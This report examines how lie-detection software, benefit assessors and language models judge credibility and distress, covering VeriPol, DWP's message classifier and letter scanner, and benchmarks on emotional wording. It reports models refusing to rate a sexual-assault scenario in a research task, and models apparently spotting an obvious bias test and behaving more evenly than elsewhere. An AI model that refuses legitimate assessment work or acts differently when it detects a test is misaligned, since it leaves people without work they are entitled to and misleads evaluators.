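Adding video has not solved the problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that fine-tuned models did well on text, but that models which could also process images struggled to use the visual information. Developers are now trying to build systems that explain their verdicts. *DeceptionX* (2026) describes a model trained first to reason about a person's behaviour on video, and then rewarded for accurate verdicts and sound reasoning. An explanation can help an officer notice a bad inference, such as "he looked away, so he is lying". But it may also make a weak verdict more persuasive, because a well-written account of someone's shifting gaze can seem like evidence.

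### What the labels record

A lie-detection program learns from examples that someone has already sorted into true and false, and its accuracy score measures how often it agrees with that sorting. For VeriPol, one experienced officer spent two years classifying the reports and discarded many whose status was uncertain. The Valencia researchers write that in most of the "false" reports the complainant had admitted lying, and that the "true" ones were cases with evidence that the robbery had happened.

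Either label can be wrong. People confess only after being questioned, and police question those they already doubt. If nobody suspected a skilled liar, that person's report would not have been labeled "false", so VeriPol could not learn what such a report looks like. Some honest people also confess under pressure. The developers' paper cites research on false confessions, yet in the pilot they counted every confession as a success for the software.

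The "true" label is also flawed, because police can more easily confirm a robbery if the victim saw the attacker's face, went to a doctor or had a neighbour as a witness. VeriPol counted these details among its signs of honesty. The program may therefore have learned to tell robberies that police can prove from those they can't. In that case, it would misclassify a true report from someone mugged from behind on an empty street.

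Officers also wrote the text that VeriPol analysed, typing up what the victim told them. Martínez Garay and her colleagues warn that an officer who doubts a story may unknowingly write it up differently, and that the software could then present the officer's opinion as a statistic. The police replied that they knew of the problem and that it was one reason they never treated the result as decisive.

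The same thing would happen with emotion if an agency trained software on its past credibility decisions. Suppose 500 calm people and 500 distressed people made claims, and 100 in each group lied. Officers caught all 200 liars but also disbelieved 100 honest people because they were calm. A program that reproduced every decision would score 100% in testing, but it would label calm people as liars twice as often as distressed people, even though both groups lied equally often. Testing it against the old decisions could not reveal this mistake.

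Courtroom data carry the same risk. Of the reports Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 24 used transcripts of real trials. Researchers using such data may infer who lied from the court's decision. If jurors disbelieve a woman because she seems too composed, her honest testimony is then labeled as a lie.

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of not knowing who lied, because the researchers tell some participants to lie. The same was true of iBorderCtrl's tests on volunteers. But lies told on instruction are artificial. Researchers rarely get both realistic lies and reliable labels of who lied, and they would need both to test these tools for asylum or benefits claims.

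### The developers' case

VeriPol's developers had a serious argument for using it, since the alternative is a police officer's judgment. Among the true reports that both VeriPol and two officers assessed, VeriPol wrongly flagged 11%, while the officers wrongly doubted 37% and 61%. If the reports were correctly labeled as true or false, an honest victim was much less likely to be doubted by the program than by either officer. The developers recommended using the score only to decide which reports to look at first, and left every decision to officers. They also noted that most of the honest reports VeriPol flagged had scores close to 50%.

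Loconte and colleagues argue more broadly that people criticise algorithms for their errors but accept human judgement as the default, despite extensive evidence that it is poor. They consider software the best method available for detecting lies in text. Even so, they prefer simple programs that people can understand when the stakes are high, and they think a more immediate use for software may be to count things such as the details in a statement, while a person draws the conclusion.

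The comparison with officers is fair only for reports that someone had been able to classify with confidence. Police in the field also had to deal with uncertain reports, and nobody knows how VeriPol performed on those. A program also makes the same mistake in every police station that uses it, whereas mistakes vary from one officer to another, as the two evaluators' results show.

Leaving the decision to a person is also weaker protection than it may seem. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which people overruled an accurate program and made its results worse, and others in which people relied on such advice too much. An officer who sees that a report is "85% likely to be false" will probably question the victim differently from one who has seen no number. In Spain, officers who thought a report was probably false called the person back for a second interview. Police told the Valencia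 researchers that they trained officers to stay polite, in case the person was innocent, and that they would rather accept some false reports than treat a real victim as a liar. They also said that people very often confessed at these interviews, but nobody appears to have recorded how often VeriPol's score led to one.

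## How do benefit offices judge distress, and what does their software miss?

Benefit offices have good reason to look for distress, because a disability claim may be about distress and a message about a late payment may come from someone in danger. But staff and software tend to notice distress in the forms they expect, such as tears on the telephone or a phrase like "can't cope". They can miss a claimant who is ill on most days but calm at her assessment, or someone who reports an emergency in one flat sentence.

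### What assessors notice

In Britain, health professionals working for contractors assess many people claiming Personal Independence Payment (PIP), and a case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then decides the claim. Under DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 1*, as it stood in January 2026, assessors record "informal observations" as well as the claimant's answers. They observe from the start of the conversation until the claimant hangs up or leaves the building. They may note the claimant's grooming, walk and manner, for example "tearfulness during a telephone assessment".

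Assessors use these observations partly to check whether a claim is consistent. The guide gives the example of a claimant who bends to pick up a handbag and later declines to bend at all because of pain. Picking up the handbag is relevant evidence because bending is the ability in question. A calm voice on the telephone is much weaker evidence against a claimant who says she panics on buses, because the assessor has not seen her on a bus.

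The guide warns that a "snapshot" of one day is not an adequate assessment. PIP generally requires that a condition affect the claimant on more than half the days in a year. Suppose that half of claimants panic on 60% of days, and so qualify, that the other half panic on 30% of days and do not, and that everyone looks distressed on bad days and calm on good ones. On the day of the assessment, 40% of those who qualify will look calm, and so will 70% of those who don't. Calm should therefore lower an assessor's estimate that a claimant qualifies from 50% to about 36%. An assessor who treated calm as decisive would wrongly doubt 40% of the people entitled to the benefit. Real assessments probably reveal even less, since many people look calm on bad days too.

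Small changes of wording in assessment guidance can alter how much distress an assessor expects. In July 2018, DWP replaced "anxious" with "panicked" in an example of someone who has difficulty with journeys, according to the change log of its *Personal independence payment assessment guide for assessment providers* (2026). An assessor who reads "panicked" may look for more dramatic signs of distress.

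Scotland runs its own disability benefit, and Social Security Scotland's *Types of information not to consider* bars staff from using informal observations they have not first discussed with the client, on the grounds that such observations rest on "uninformed and untested assumptions". Its examples include letting how energetic or positive people sound on the phone affect trust in what they say about their mental health, and noticing that someone who rarely leaves the house because of anxiety is out when she answers a call. Staff may raise such observations with the client, who might explain, for instance, that her sister had driven her to the doctor. The office loses some evidence under this rule, including the occasional observation that would have exposed a false claim, but claimants can respond to any observation it does use.

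### "Sit and squirm"

People who are refused disability benefits by the US Social Security Administration (SSA) can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Many claims depend on pain or anxiety, which no scan can measure. Some judges have watched whether claimants who reported severe pain squirmed during the hearing, and have counted sitting still against them.

Appeals courts came to call this the "sit and squirm" test. In *Martin v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (on Justia), a federal appeals court quoted an earlier ruling that described the test as "infamous and thoroughly discredited". Under that ruling, judges may consider what they see in the hearing room but must cite other evidence before refusing a claim based on pain. The court sent Martin's case back with an order to award benefits.

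Guidance from SAMHSA, a US government health agency, explains the practical objection to judging claimants by how they appear at a hearing. A claimant might sit for two hours without obvious discomfort, but the legal test is whether she can work day after day. The hearings are also audio-recorded, so reviewers can't see how she sat.

Courts have not agreed on how much a claimant's demeanour should count. In *Monroig v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (1982), the U.S. District Court for the District of Puerto Rico objected that the judge who refused the claim had not conducted the hearing himself, because a claimant's face, speech and walk go "a long way to prove" whether he is sincere. In *Perez*, which Mass Legal Services summarises, a court accepted a judge's observation of the claimant's demeanour as substantial evidence that she could work, given how little medical evidence there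 was. That gives demeanour more weight when there is less evidence to check it against. Judges could also look for the wrong signs of suffering. According to the case-law site Leagle, one refused the claim of a man named Gilcrist, who had back pain, partly because he lacked signs of long suffering such as "drawn features".

Until 2016, the Social Security Administration's (SSA) instructions encouraged judges to think in terms of truthfulness. *SSR 96-7p*, a ruling that bound SSA's adjudicators, explained when they had to make a finding on the credibility of a claimant's statements about symptoms. *SSR 16-3p* (2016) replaced it and dropped the word "credibility". SSA acted on advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, to make clear that evaluating symptoms is not an examination of character.

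Under the 2016 ruling, adjudicators first ask whether the claimant has a medical condition that could reasonably produce the symptoms she describes. If so, they use the whole record to judge how intense and persistent the symptoms are and how far they limit her work. They must give specific reasons, and they may not set out to determine whether she is "a truthful person".

The ruling moves the question from honesty to need, but adjudicators still consider the claimant's demeanour. They compare her statements with personal observations of her, including notes by staff who interviewed her by telephone. If she has not sought treatment, the ruling requires them to consider possible reasons and lists ten, such as cost or a mental illness that she does not know she has. It has no similar list of reasons why a claimant might seem calm. An adjudicator who once refused a woman because her composure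 made her unbelievable could now refuse her because it was inconsistent with her reported anxiety.

### From a journal message to a red flag

DWP's message tool for Universal Credit analyses only the words a claimant types to her case manager, so it cannot take her manner into account. Before DWP introduced it, specialist staff called advanced customer support agents flagged urgent messages by hand, which took over 24 hours. The software now screens every journal message, about 2 million a month, according to DWP.

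The tool starts from a constant, adds the weights of the phrases it finds in a message, and flags the message in red if the resulting probability passes a threshold. Its search patterns can match variants such as "cant cope" and "can't cope". Case managers can remove a flag or add one by hand.

The weights come from past messages. DWP took 53,635 messages that the specialist agents had flagged as urgent and a random sample of about 5.35 million others. It trained the model on 80% of these messages and tested it on the rest. A phrase that is much more common in the urgent messages than in the others gets a high weight.

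DWP's record of the tool omits the phrases, weights and threshold, so the figures in this table are invented. They are based on an assumed constant of −5 and an assumed threshold of 5%.

| Message | Matches and weights | Total | Probability | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't cope and there's no food in the house" | can't cope (3), no food (2.5) | 0.5 | 62% | Yes |
| "I'm sick to death of this website" | death (2.5) | −2.5 | 8% | Yes |
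| "The meter ran out on Tuesday and my insulin is in the fridge. When is my payment due?" | none | −5 | 0.7% | No |

The third writer is in the most immediate physical danger, since insulin spoils in the heat and she may have no more. Anyone who knows what insulin is will see this at once, but the program has no phrase for it. DWP could add one, but it would then need others for oxygen machines, dialysis and every other way a power cut can kill.

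Lowering the threshold would not help either, because every message without a listed phrase gets the same probability, set only by the constant. A threshold low enough to flag one of these messages would flag them all.

### How many messages it catches

For 2024, DWP reported a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7%. Converting these into numbers of messages requires assuming what share are urgent. The natural assumption is 1%, roughly the share in the development data, but the true share may differ because DWP chose how many non-urgent messages to sample.

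On that assumption, 20,000 of the 2 million messages each month are urgent. The tool catches about 15,900 of them and misses about 4,100. It also wrongly flags about 88,000 others, so the case managers see roughly 104,000 red messages. If 2% were urgent and precision and recall stayed the same, all these figures would double.

The flag is informative despite its low precision. It appears on about 80% of urgent messages and 4.5% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 18. In the lie-detection experiments, the ratio for an ordinary observer's judgment that someone was truthful was about 1.17. Words that express danger are evidently much better evidence of urgency than a person's manner is of honesty.

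The false alarms also do less harm than their number suggests, since staff are supposed to read every message anyway. The 88,000 wrongly flagged messages are under 5% of the monthly total, and they lengthen the queue for everyone else by about that much. DWP could probably lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, as long as case managers kept taking the flags seriously when well over five in six were wrong.

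The department says it monitors accuracy and precision on a dashboard and can retrain the model if either becomes unacceptable. Neither figure would reveal a rise in missed emergencies. Accuracy, in its usual sense, is the share of all messages that the tool classifies correctly, which is about 95% on the assumptions above. A tool that never flagged anything would score 99%, because 99% of messages are not urgent. Recall, the share of urgent messages that the tool flags, would reveal such a rise. DWP published recall for 2024 but does not list it among the figures on the dashboard.

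### The messages nobody labelled

Even the 79.7% is probably too high. The specialist agents whose flags trained the tool did not read every message and flagged only those containing particular keywords. DWP acknowledges that its data may count some urgent messages without those words as non-urgent. If the 2024 figure relies on the same kind of labels, it measures only the share of urgent messages with keywords that the tool caught.

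True recall depends on what share of urgent messages lack the keywords and what share of those the tool catches. Nobody has published either number. If a quarter lack the keywords and the tool catches none of them, true recall is 0.75 × 79.7%, or about 60%. The table shows true recall under different assumptions.

| Urgent messages without the keywords | True recall if the tool catches none of these | True recall if it catches one in five |
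|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 74% |
| 25% | 60% | 65% |
| 40% | 48% | 56% |

In the 25% case, there would be about another 6,700 urgent messages a month besides the 20,000 visible ones, and the number missed would rise from about 4,100 to about 10,700. The same flaw could also make the tool look less precise than it is, because some of its supposed false alarms may have been urgent messages that the agents never labelled. Its true precision would then be higher than 15.3%.

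Training makes the problem harder to fix. If the data contain messages like the one about insulin, labelled as non-urgent, the model learns that such wording means nothing is wrong. VeriPol, the Spanish police program, could not learn what a skilled liar's robbery report looks like because nobody had caught the liar. The message tool has the same difficulty with emergencies that no keyword revealed.

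Staff corrections can help, since DWP uses flags that staff add by hand to retrain the model. Under DWP's staff guidance, *Journal messaging*, messages that raise concern about a claimant's wellbeing should be flagged automatically, and anyone who finds one that wasn't must raise the alarm. But a case manager sees a wrong red flag immediately, and finds a missed message only when they reach it in the ordinary queue. By then the emergency may have passed, and a busy case manager may deal with the problem without adding a flag. The model may therefore get more corrections for its false alarms than for its misses.

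People who are numb after trauma, used to repeating their story or wary of showing feelings to officials may write flatly, without the expected words. The department recognises that non-standard spelling can produce wrong predictions. It removes very rare words and phrases when preparing the data, which may include unusual misspellings, so the software may ignore a word like "suacidle". This is more likely to affect people with dyslexia or limited English.

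Claimants may also have a reason to hide their distress. When a couple claims together, each partner can read everything in the journal, which is why the guidance forbids staff to mention support for domestic abuse there. A woman who knows her violent partner can read her messages might write only, "Can I change my appointment to a day when I can come alone?" A case manager with some training could find that worrying, but it contains no word for fear. People who manage their claims by telephone can't use the online journal, so the tool has no messages from them to analyse.

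The program also reads each message without the claimant's history. DWP defends this choice because it reduces the sensitive information that the tool processes, which does benefit claimants. But "still no payment" gets the same score whether the sender is mildly annoyed or wrote last week that she had stopped eating so that her children could eat.

DWP says it considered using large language models for this task but does not currently use them. A language model might recognise the danger in the message about insulin, but experiments described in the next section show that tone can sway such models too.

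### The letter scanner

The department uses a small language model to read its post. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two tools for "whitemail", the letters and other papers that arrive by post and are not DWP forms. About 25,000 such documents arrive each day. Booth (2025) writes in a Guardian report, *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader*, that human reading used to take weeks and the software can do it in a day.

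The system converts each scanned letter, including any handwriting, into text and removes personal details. The vulnerability scanner then checks the text for signs of eight kinds of vulnerability, such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drug or alcohol misuse. If it finds one, it adds the letter's reference number and the kind of vulnerability to a daily report. An analytics team reviews the report and passes cases to staff who can help. The other tool sorts the remaining letters by subject, such as a change of address.

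Both tools use BART, a model that Facebook's researchers published in 2019, in a version with about 406 million parameters. Its developers trained this version to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, it should judge that "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar". This training lets the model sort texts into categories without having seen labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The program turns each category into a sentence, such as "This letter is about domestic abuse", and the model estimates how likely that sentence is to follow from the letter. DWP chooses the wording of each category and sets a threshold for the estimate.

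The scanner should therefore handle indirect wording better than phrase matching does. A letter that reads "He has taken my bank card and I am staying at my sister's" might score highly for domestic abuse even though it contains neither word. But the department chose the categories, and a letter has to fit one of them. Someone who reports flatly that the heating has been off since November may or may not count as in financial hardship.

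The tests before launch were small. Developers used at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed. DWP says the model handled the test set "without failure". But a scanner that misses 18% of the letters on a theme would still have about a 5% chance of getting 15 out of 15 right, so a perfect score on one theme doesn't rule out many misses. If 1% of the 25,000 daily documents came from people at risk and the scanner missed 18% of those, it would miss 45 documents a day.

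The developers also used these documents to adjust the category descriptions and thresholds, so a perfect score is partly a result of adjusting until everything passed. The synthetic material for the vulnerability scanner came from dummy letters written by DWP's Advanced Customer Support team, whose agents had also flagged the journal messages by keyword. The team was a sensible choice because its members are the department's experts on vulnerable people, but a dummy letter they write to represent a suicidal claimant will probably contain what they expect such a person to write. Both tools may therefore have been trained or tested on the same specialists' idea of distress.

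After the scanner launched, staff reviewed its output every day and adjusted the thresholds. DWP reports that precision improved but has published no figures for precision or recall. Raising a threshold usually improves precision by dropping the less obvious cases, which would include many flatly written letters. To learn how many cases the scanner now misses, someone would have to read a sample of the letters it did not flag.

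DWP does not tell claimants that software has read their letters. According to The Independent, an internal assessment concluded that they "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". One argument for secrecy is that people who know what the scanner looks for could write to suit it, but secrecy most harms people who would not think to mention danger in a letter about a change of address. If DWP's letters asked people to state plainly whether they are unsafe or have no food or medicine, this would help people who write without emotion more than people who exaggerate, because the latter already know to sound desperate.

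### Whether staff make up for the misses

DWP's main answer to all these weaknesses is that neither tool decides whether anyone gets a benefit. It says that the letter scanner does not influence entitlement or payment amounts, and that its older casework processes continue alongside the scanner. Staff still review and answer the journal messages that the other tool does not flag. In *Social Security Benefits* (Western, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Andrew Western said that DWP does not let AI replace a person's judgement in deciding or refusing a payment. In January 2026 he wrote that DWP also does not use AI to automate decisions about access to its services.

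Nothing in the public record contradicts this, and it is an important difference from the lie detectors that British councils once used on benefit callers. A missed flag cannot by itself cause a refusal, but it can leave an urgent message in the ordinary queue. How much harm that does depends on how long the queue is and whether staff recognise the danger when they reach the message.

A union report in November described a staffing crisis that exposes vulnerable claimants to inappropriate sanctions and poor support, according to Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming 'vulnerable' claimants* (2026). A union has an interest in more staff, but a shortage would weaken the safeguard DWP relies on. At a Work and Pensions Committee evidence session in September, the MP Rushanara Ali said she had written to the department three times in August about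 a claimant who had become suicidal, but had received no substantive reply (*Safeguarding and culture at DWP*, 2026). The minister, Stephen Timms, apologised. Ali had already alerted the department, so better detection of distress would not have been enough.

DWP has also begun showing claimants' support needs in a banner at the top of the journal screen. Daphne Hall of the National Association of Welfare Rights Advisers welcomed this in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants* (2026), the record of a session in June. The banner could supply some of the context the message tool lacks, because a case manager who knows a claimant has diabetes will read a flat message about a power cut differently. But only DWP staff can fill it in, and Hall doubted that they look for the information. She had also seen staff take no notice of vulnerability markers on claimants' files.

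The department cannot yet say how often its staff make up for what the software misses. It does count safeguarding concerns and referrals from health assessments, where professionals speak to the claimant directly. Gail Allsopp, its chief medical adviser, told the September session that in about 1.3 million assessments the professionals had serious safeguarding concerns around 1,500 times and referred 991 cases to local authorities. She said the department still had to build the systems to track such referrals on the operational side of DWP, which includes Universal Credit case managers.

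The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, found that the department was experimenting in valuable ways but needed to apply good practice more consistently. In a newer experiment, reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP is testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for staff to review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Such a model flags claims that may be wrong, not people who may be in danger. If DWP ever fed it journal messages or the red flags raised on them, a claimant's plea for help could become a reason to investigate her, and people who feared that would have one more reason to write without emotion.

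## Does emotional wording change a language model's judgement of a claim?

Unlike DWP's list of phrases, a language model processes meaning and tone, so emotional wording might change its answer. In the experiments so far, emotional wording has made almost no difference when a fixed rule settles the case. It has made more difference when a model judges urgency, and the evidence on open questions such as guilt is mixed. None of these experiments tested whether emotional wording makes a model more likely to judge a claimant credible, which matters most in a credibility decision.

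### Cases that a fixed rule settles

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether emotional wording changes a model's decisions under fixed rules. It uses nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, each with a rule that gives one right answer. In one, a lender must refuse anyone with a credit score below 680, and the applicant's score is 672. One version of the case adds a vivid story about insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds a passage of about the same length on something unrelated, such as a botanical garden. To check that the models respond to the facts, a further version raises the score to 700, which should turn the refusal into an approval.

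Chun and Elkins ran the cases on three models from 2023 and 2024 (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 2025 versions of five others (GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 32B). Across more than 16,000 responses, the emotional story lowered the rate of favourable decisions by 0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral passage, with a margin of error from −1.7 to +1.4. More intense stories had no larger effect than mild ones.

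They also express the result as Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

The paper's measured effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.003. If half of applicants succeed with the neutral passage, an effect that size changes the success rate by 0.15 percentage points. The paper's estimate for comparable effects on people is 0.3 to 0.8, which would raise a 50% success rate to between 65% and 86%. The human range comes from older research on other tasks, because nobody gave these nine cases to people, but the difference is so large that a better comparison would probably not eliminate it.

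In the main experiment, the researchers labelled the story inadmissible and told the models to ignore it. Real claims seldom come with such a label, so the researchers also tested the models with these protections removed. Without the instruction, the story raised favourable decisions by 1.0 percentage point. In a separate test, they deleted the rule against personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. The increase was then 2.4 points, with a margin of error from −1.1 to +5.8. Chun and Elkins treat this as practically zero, but the margin includes an increase of nearly 60 approvals in every 1,000 cases.

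The average can also be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The decision differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), slightly more often against the applicant than in their favour. Some of these differences are due to chance, because the researchers used a setting that adds randomness to each answer. They also ran a small pilot with more manipulative stories, written by another model. The average shift was again small, at 0.6 points, but decisions differed in 43% of the pairs. This rate is so far above 2.9% that it may come from how the pilot matched its cases, so the pilot is weak evidence either way.

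The study used deliberately irrelevant stories. The models received each credit score as an established fact and were not asked whether the applicant was telling the truth. The study is good evidence that sympathy does not make these models depart from a clear rule, but it does not test whether a model would find a tearful account of soldiers at the door more believable than a flat one.

Chun and Elkins examined the reasoning that DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its working, produced for these cases. Whenever it received an emotional story, it mentioned the story and then rejected it as irrelevant. That was correct here because the rules excluded personal distress, even from emergency triage. But distress counts under the rules for some claims, such as those for the British disability benefit PIP. Rejecting descriptions of distress would be a serious fault in those assessments, because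 the model could be discarding evidence.

#### Immigration rules

In five extra cases on American immigration rules, emotional stories raised favourable decisions by a small but detectable 0.8 points (margin of error 0.4 to 1.1). The largest shift in any one case was 2.1 points, on whether an applicant for citizenship had spent enough time in the country. Llama 3 8B, one of the smallest models, shifted by 6.1 points across the five cases. An agency that picked a small model to save money or to keep data on its own computers might therefore get more bias than the average suggests.

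In a case about whether someone had applied for asylum before the deadline, accounts of torture and persecution did not change the judgement of any of the eight models. Chun and Elkins had avoided rules with many exceptions, because under such rules an emotional story can change the right answer. American law, however, can excuse a late asylum application when, for instance, the effects of past persecution made it late, so an official would need to consider whether an account of torture explains the delay. A model that disregarded the account could refuse someone whom the law protects.

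An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in previous research. The judges' rulings varied with how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o followed precedent whether he was sympathetic or not, and it still did so when given instructions meant to make it behave more like the judges.

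### Verdicts, blame and sympathy

Many claims have no threshold to apply, so someone has to judge whether a person acted reasonably, deserves help or is of good character. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested this kind of judgement with JuryBench, in which 20 models decided 500 disputed criminal cases. The models ranged from GPT-4o Mini (2024) to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and decided the cases with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant appealed to the jury's feelings. The test produced 432,000 decisions, which Wu scored for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

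The statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. Fifteen models were harsher on average after the statement and five were milder. The average changes were small, from 0.59 points harsher with Qwen3 to 0.55 points milder with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average changed by 0.05 points.

Wu suggests that the simulated jurors, like human ones, may have taken strong emotion as a sign of guilt. The comparison cannot establish that, because a statement contains much more than emotion. In one case, a woman tells the jury that she stabbed her partner in terror as he came at her with a bottle, which is both a defence and an admission. In many of their reasons, Grok and a few GPT models treated an expression of regret as an admission. A juror played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that inconsistent statements "further weaken credibility".

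JuryBench has a more direct measure of emotion, a practising lawyer's rating of how emotionally powerful each statement was. In a modest majority of models, the more powerful statements went with milder verdicts, but in others, including Claude Haiku 4.5, they went with harsher ones. Emotion may therefore have helped many defendants slightly while the content of their statements hurt them. Something similar could happen to a claimant who writes a long, heartfelt account, because each added detail could contradict an earlier interview. Canadian adjudicators cited contradictions far more often than demeanour when they refused asylum claims.

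Whether the defendant's background suited the juror's politics had a stronger effect than either emotion or remorse. An agency is unlikely to give its software a political identity, but it may well give it a role, such as an experienced fraud investigator. If roles work as Wu's juror profiles did, the role could affect the software's judgement more than the claimant's tone does.

#### Who is to blame for the need

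*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. People whose need had an outside cause, such as losing a job after months of weak sales, received $469 more on average than people who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting to look for better work. Those in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as losing a job after missing shifts through drinking. Among people with a stigmatised cause, those who described a step towards recovery received $795 more than those who did not. These differences are large, given that an equal split among five people would be $2,000 each.

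The experiment varied blame, which is a fact about the claim, but did not vary emotional wording, and every appeal ended with thanks. Blame still matters here because emotional accounts often explain how things went wrong. A claimant who writes that she began drinking after her brother's death, rather than only that she cannot pay the rent, gives the model information that could cost her money, even under a scheme that pays regardless of fault. Lukk notes that people also give less to those they blame, but the benchmark cannot show whether the models were harsher than human officials, because no officials judged these appeals.

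The models showed less racial bias when the comparison was obvious. If appeals differed only in names that suggested the writers' race, the typical model gave everyone an equal share every time. Once the appeals also described different situations, the average gap by race grew from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the first setup as a test of bias. When the obvious comparison was about blame, however, the typical model split the money equally only 3% of the time. An experiment that shows a model a tearful and a flat version of one claim side by side might likewise underestimate how differently the model treats them when they arrive a month apart.

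#### Sympathy for victims

A much smaller experiment tested whether models rate people more favourably when they have suffered harm. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models from 2025 to rate the trustworthiness and moral character of a student whose classmate borrowed her iPad. The models rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke it than when the classmate returned it undamaged. The increase was 0.5 in the research on people that Liu used for comparison.

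Liu used only a few scenarios and ten valid answers for each, so the exact figures mean little. The direction of the effect still matters because the rating included trustworthiness. In a credibility decision, it is uncertain whether the harm happened. A model that provisionally accepted a claimant's account of an attack might rate her as more trustworthy because of the attack, then count that trustworthiness in favour of her account. Liu's experiment cannot show whether this happens, because it presented the broken iPad as a fact.

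Several models would not rate a woman in a scenario about sexual assault. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable score for either version of the scenario, although Liu allowed up to 30 attempts for each. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave none for one of the versions. A tool that refused like this while sorting asylum interviews could leave out accounts of rape, or delay them until someone noticed.

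Liu also tested the halo effect, in which one impressive quality influences unrelated judgements. On the same facts, the models awarded employees suing for discrimination about 1.6 to 3 times as much when the company was prestigious as when it was ordinary. Human awards differed by a factor of three. The prestige of a doctor's job or an expert witness's university had a smaller effect on the models, and its direction varied.

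### How urgent a message sounds

Emotional wording is a better reason to change a judgement of urgency than one of credibility, because someone who writes that the pain is unbearable may need help sooner. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians with five models from 2024 or 2025 on medical cases. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. For each case, a model or physician judged whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed a test or referral. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of three physicians had said about the original text.

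The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite posts from a medical forum and messages to cancer clinics in two ways. One rewrite made them more emphatic, with mild additions such as "really" and "very", and the other added hedges such as "maybe" and "a bit". After the emphatic rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points, and the physicians' accuracy fell by about half as much. The table gives accuracy before and after that rewrite.

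| Messages and question | Physicians, original | Physicians, emphatic | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forum posts, average of three questions | 88.1% | 83.1% | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| All cancer messages, average of three questions | 89.9% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 80.5% |
| Steady cases: manage at home? | 91.5% | 91.3% | 93.9% | 90.9% |
| Steady cases: see a clinician? | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
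| Steady cases: test or referral? | 91.7% | 93.6% | 91.6% | 86.4% |

The researchers separately analyzed the "steady" cases, in which most physicians gave the same answer to both versions, in case a rewrite had changed the medical meaning. GPT-4o still lost 3 to 8 points on them, so it changed some answers where most physicians saw no reason to. But the researchers chose these cases because the physicians' answers held steady, so the first two rows are a fairer comparison of how easily each changes its answers. GPT-4o lost about 10 points there, compared with the physicians' 5.

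Qwen2.5 did worse than GPT-4o, losing 11 to 17 points on the steady cases after the emphatic rewrite. MedGemma barely changed on two of the three questions, but it started far less accurate than GPT-4o and so had less accuracy to lose. The researchers also swapped the patients' gender in some cases, a change that adds no emotion. GPT-4o then lost at most 3 points on the steady cases, so its larger losses were probably related to tone. DeepSeek-R1 lost 23 points on one question when only the gender changed, which suggests that almost any edit could make it less accurate.

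Models tended to recommend more care than patients needed, and rewording often made this worse. That means wasted appointments for patients, and in a benefits office the same tendency would make other claimants wait longer. In individual cases, rewording could also lead models to recommend too little care. One cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty swallowing and asked whether the treatment was responsible. The hedged rewrite added little more than "some" and "likely". Physicians wanted the patient seen and tested in both versions, but four of the five models, including GPT-4o, dropped both recommendations after the rewrite.

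Hedging could also make the models' advice more cautious. When another patient reported stomach pain after a spicy lunch, a more tentative version of the message led all five models to recommend a test or referral that the physicians thought unnecessary. Neither a person who plays down an emergency out of politeness nor the agency running such software can predict how it will respond.

#### Patients who exaggerate or play things down

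A careful reader allows for the writer's habits. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in five comes from someone in an emergency. Among people who report their symptoms accurately, 60% of those in an emergency and 5% of the others write that this is the worst pain of their lives. Among people who exaggerate, the figures are 90% and 60%. The phrase then raises the chance of an emergency from 20% to 75% if the writer is accurate, but only to about 27% if the writer exaggerates. The reader's judgement therefore depends heavily on which kind of person wrote the message, and a wrong guess could be disastrous.

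*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can allow for the way patients describe their symptoms. Seven openly available models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, already old when the paper appeared, read messages from simulated patients and chose one of four levels of urgency. Some patients reported their symptoms accurately, while others exaggerated them or played them down. Larger models were better at recognising a patient's style, but this did not reliably improve their judgement of urgency. Models tended to rate cases of middling urgency at one extreme or the other.

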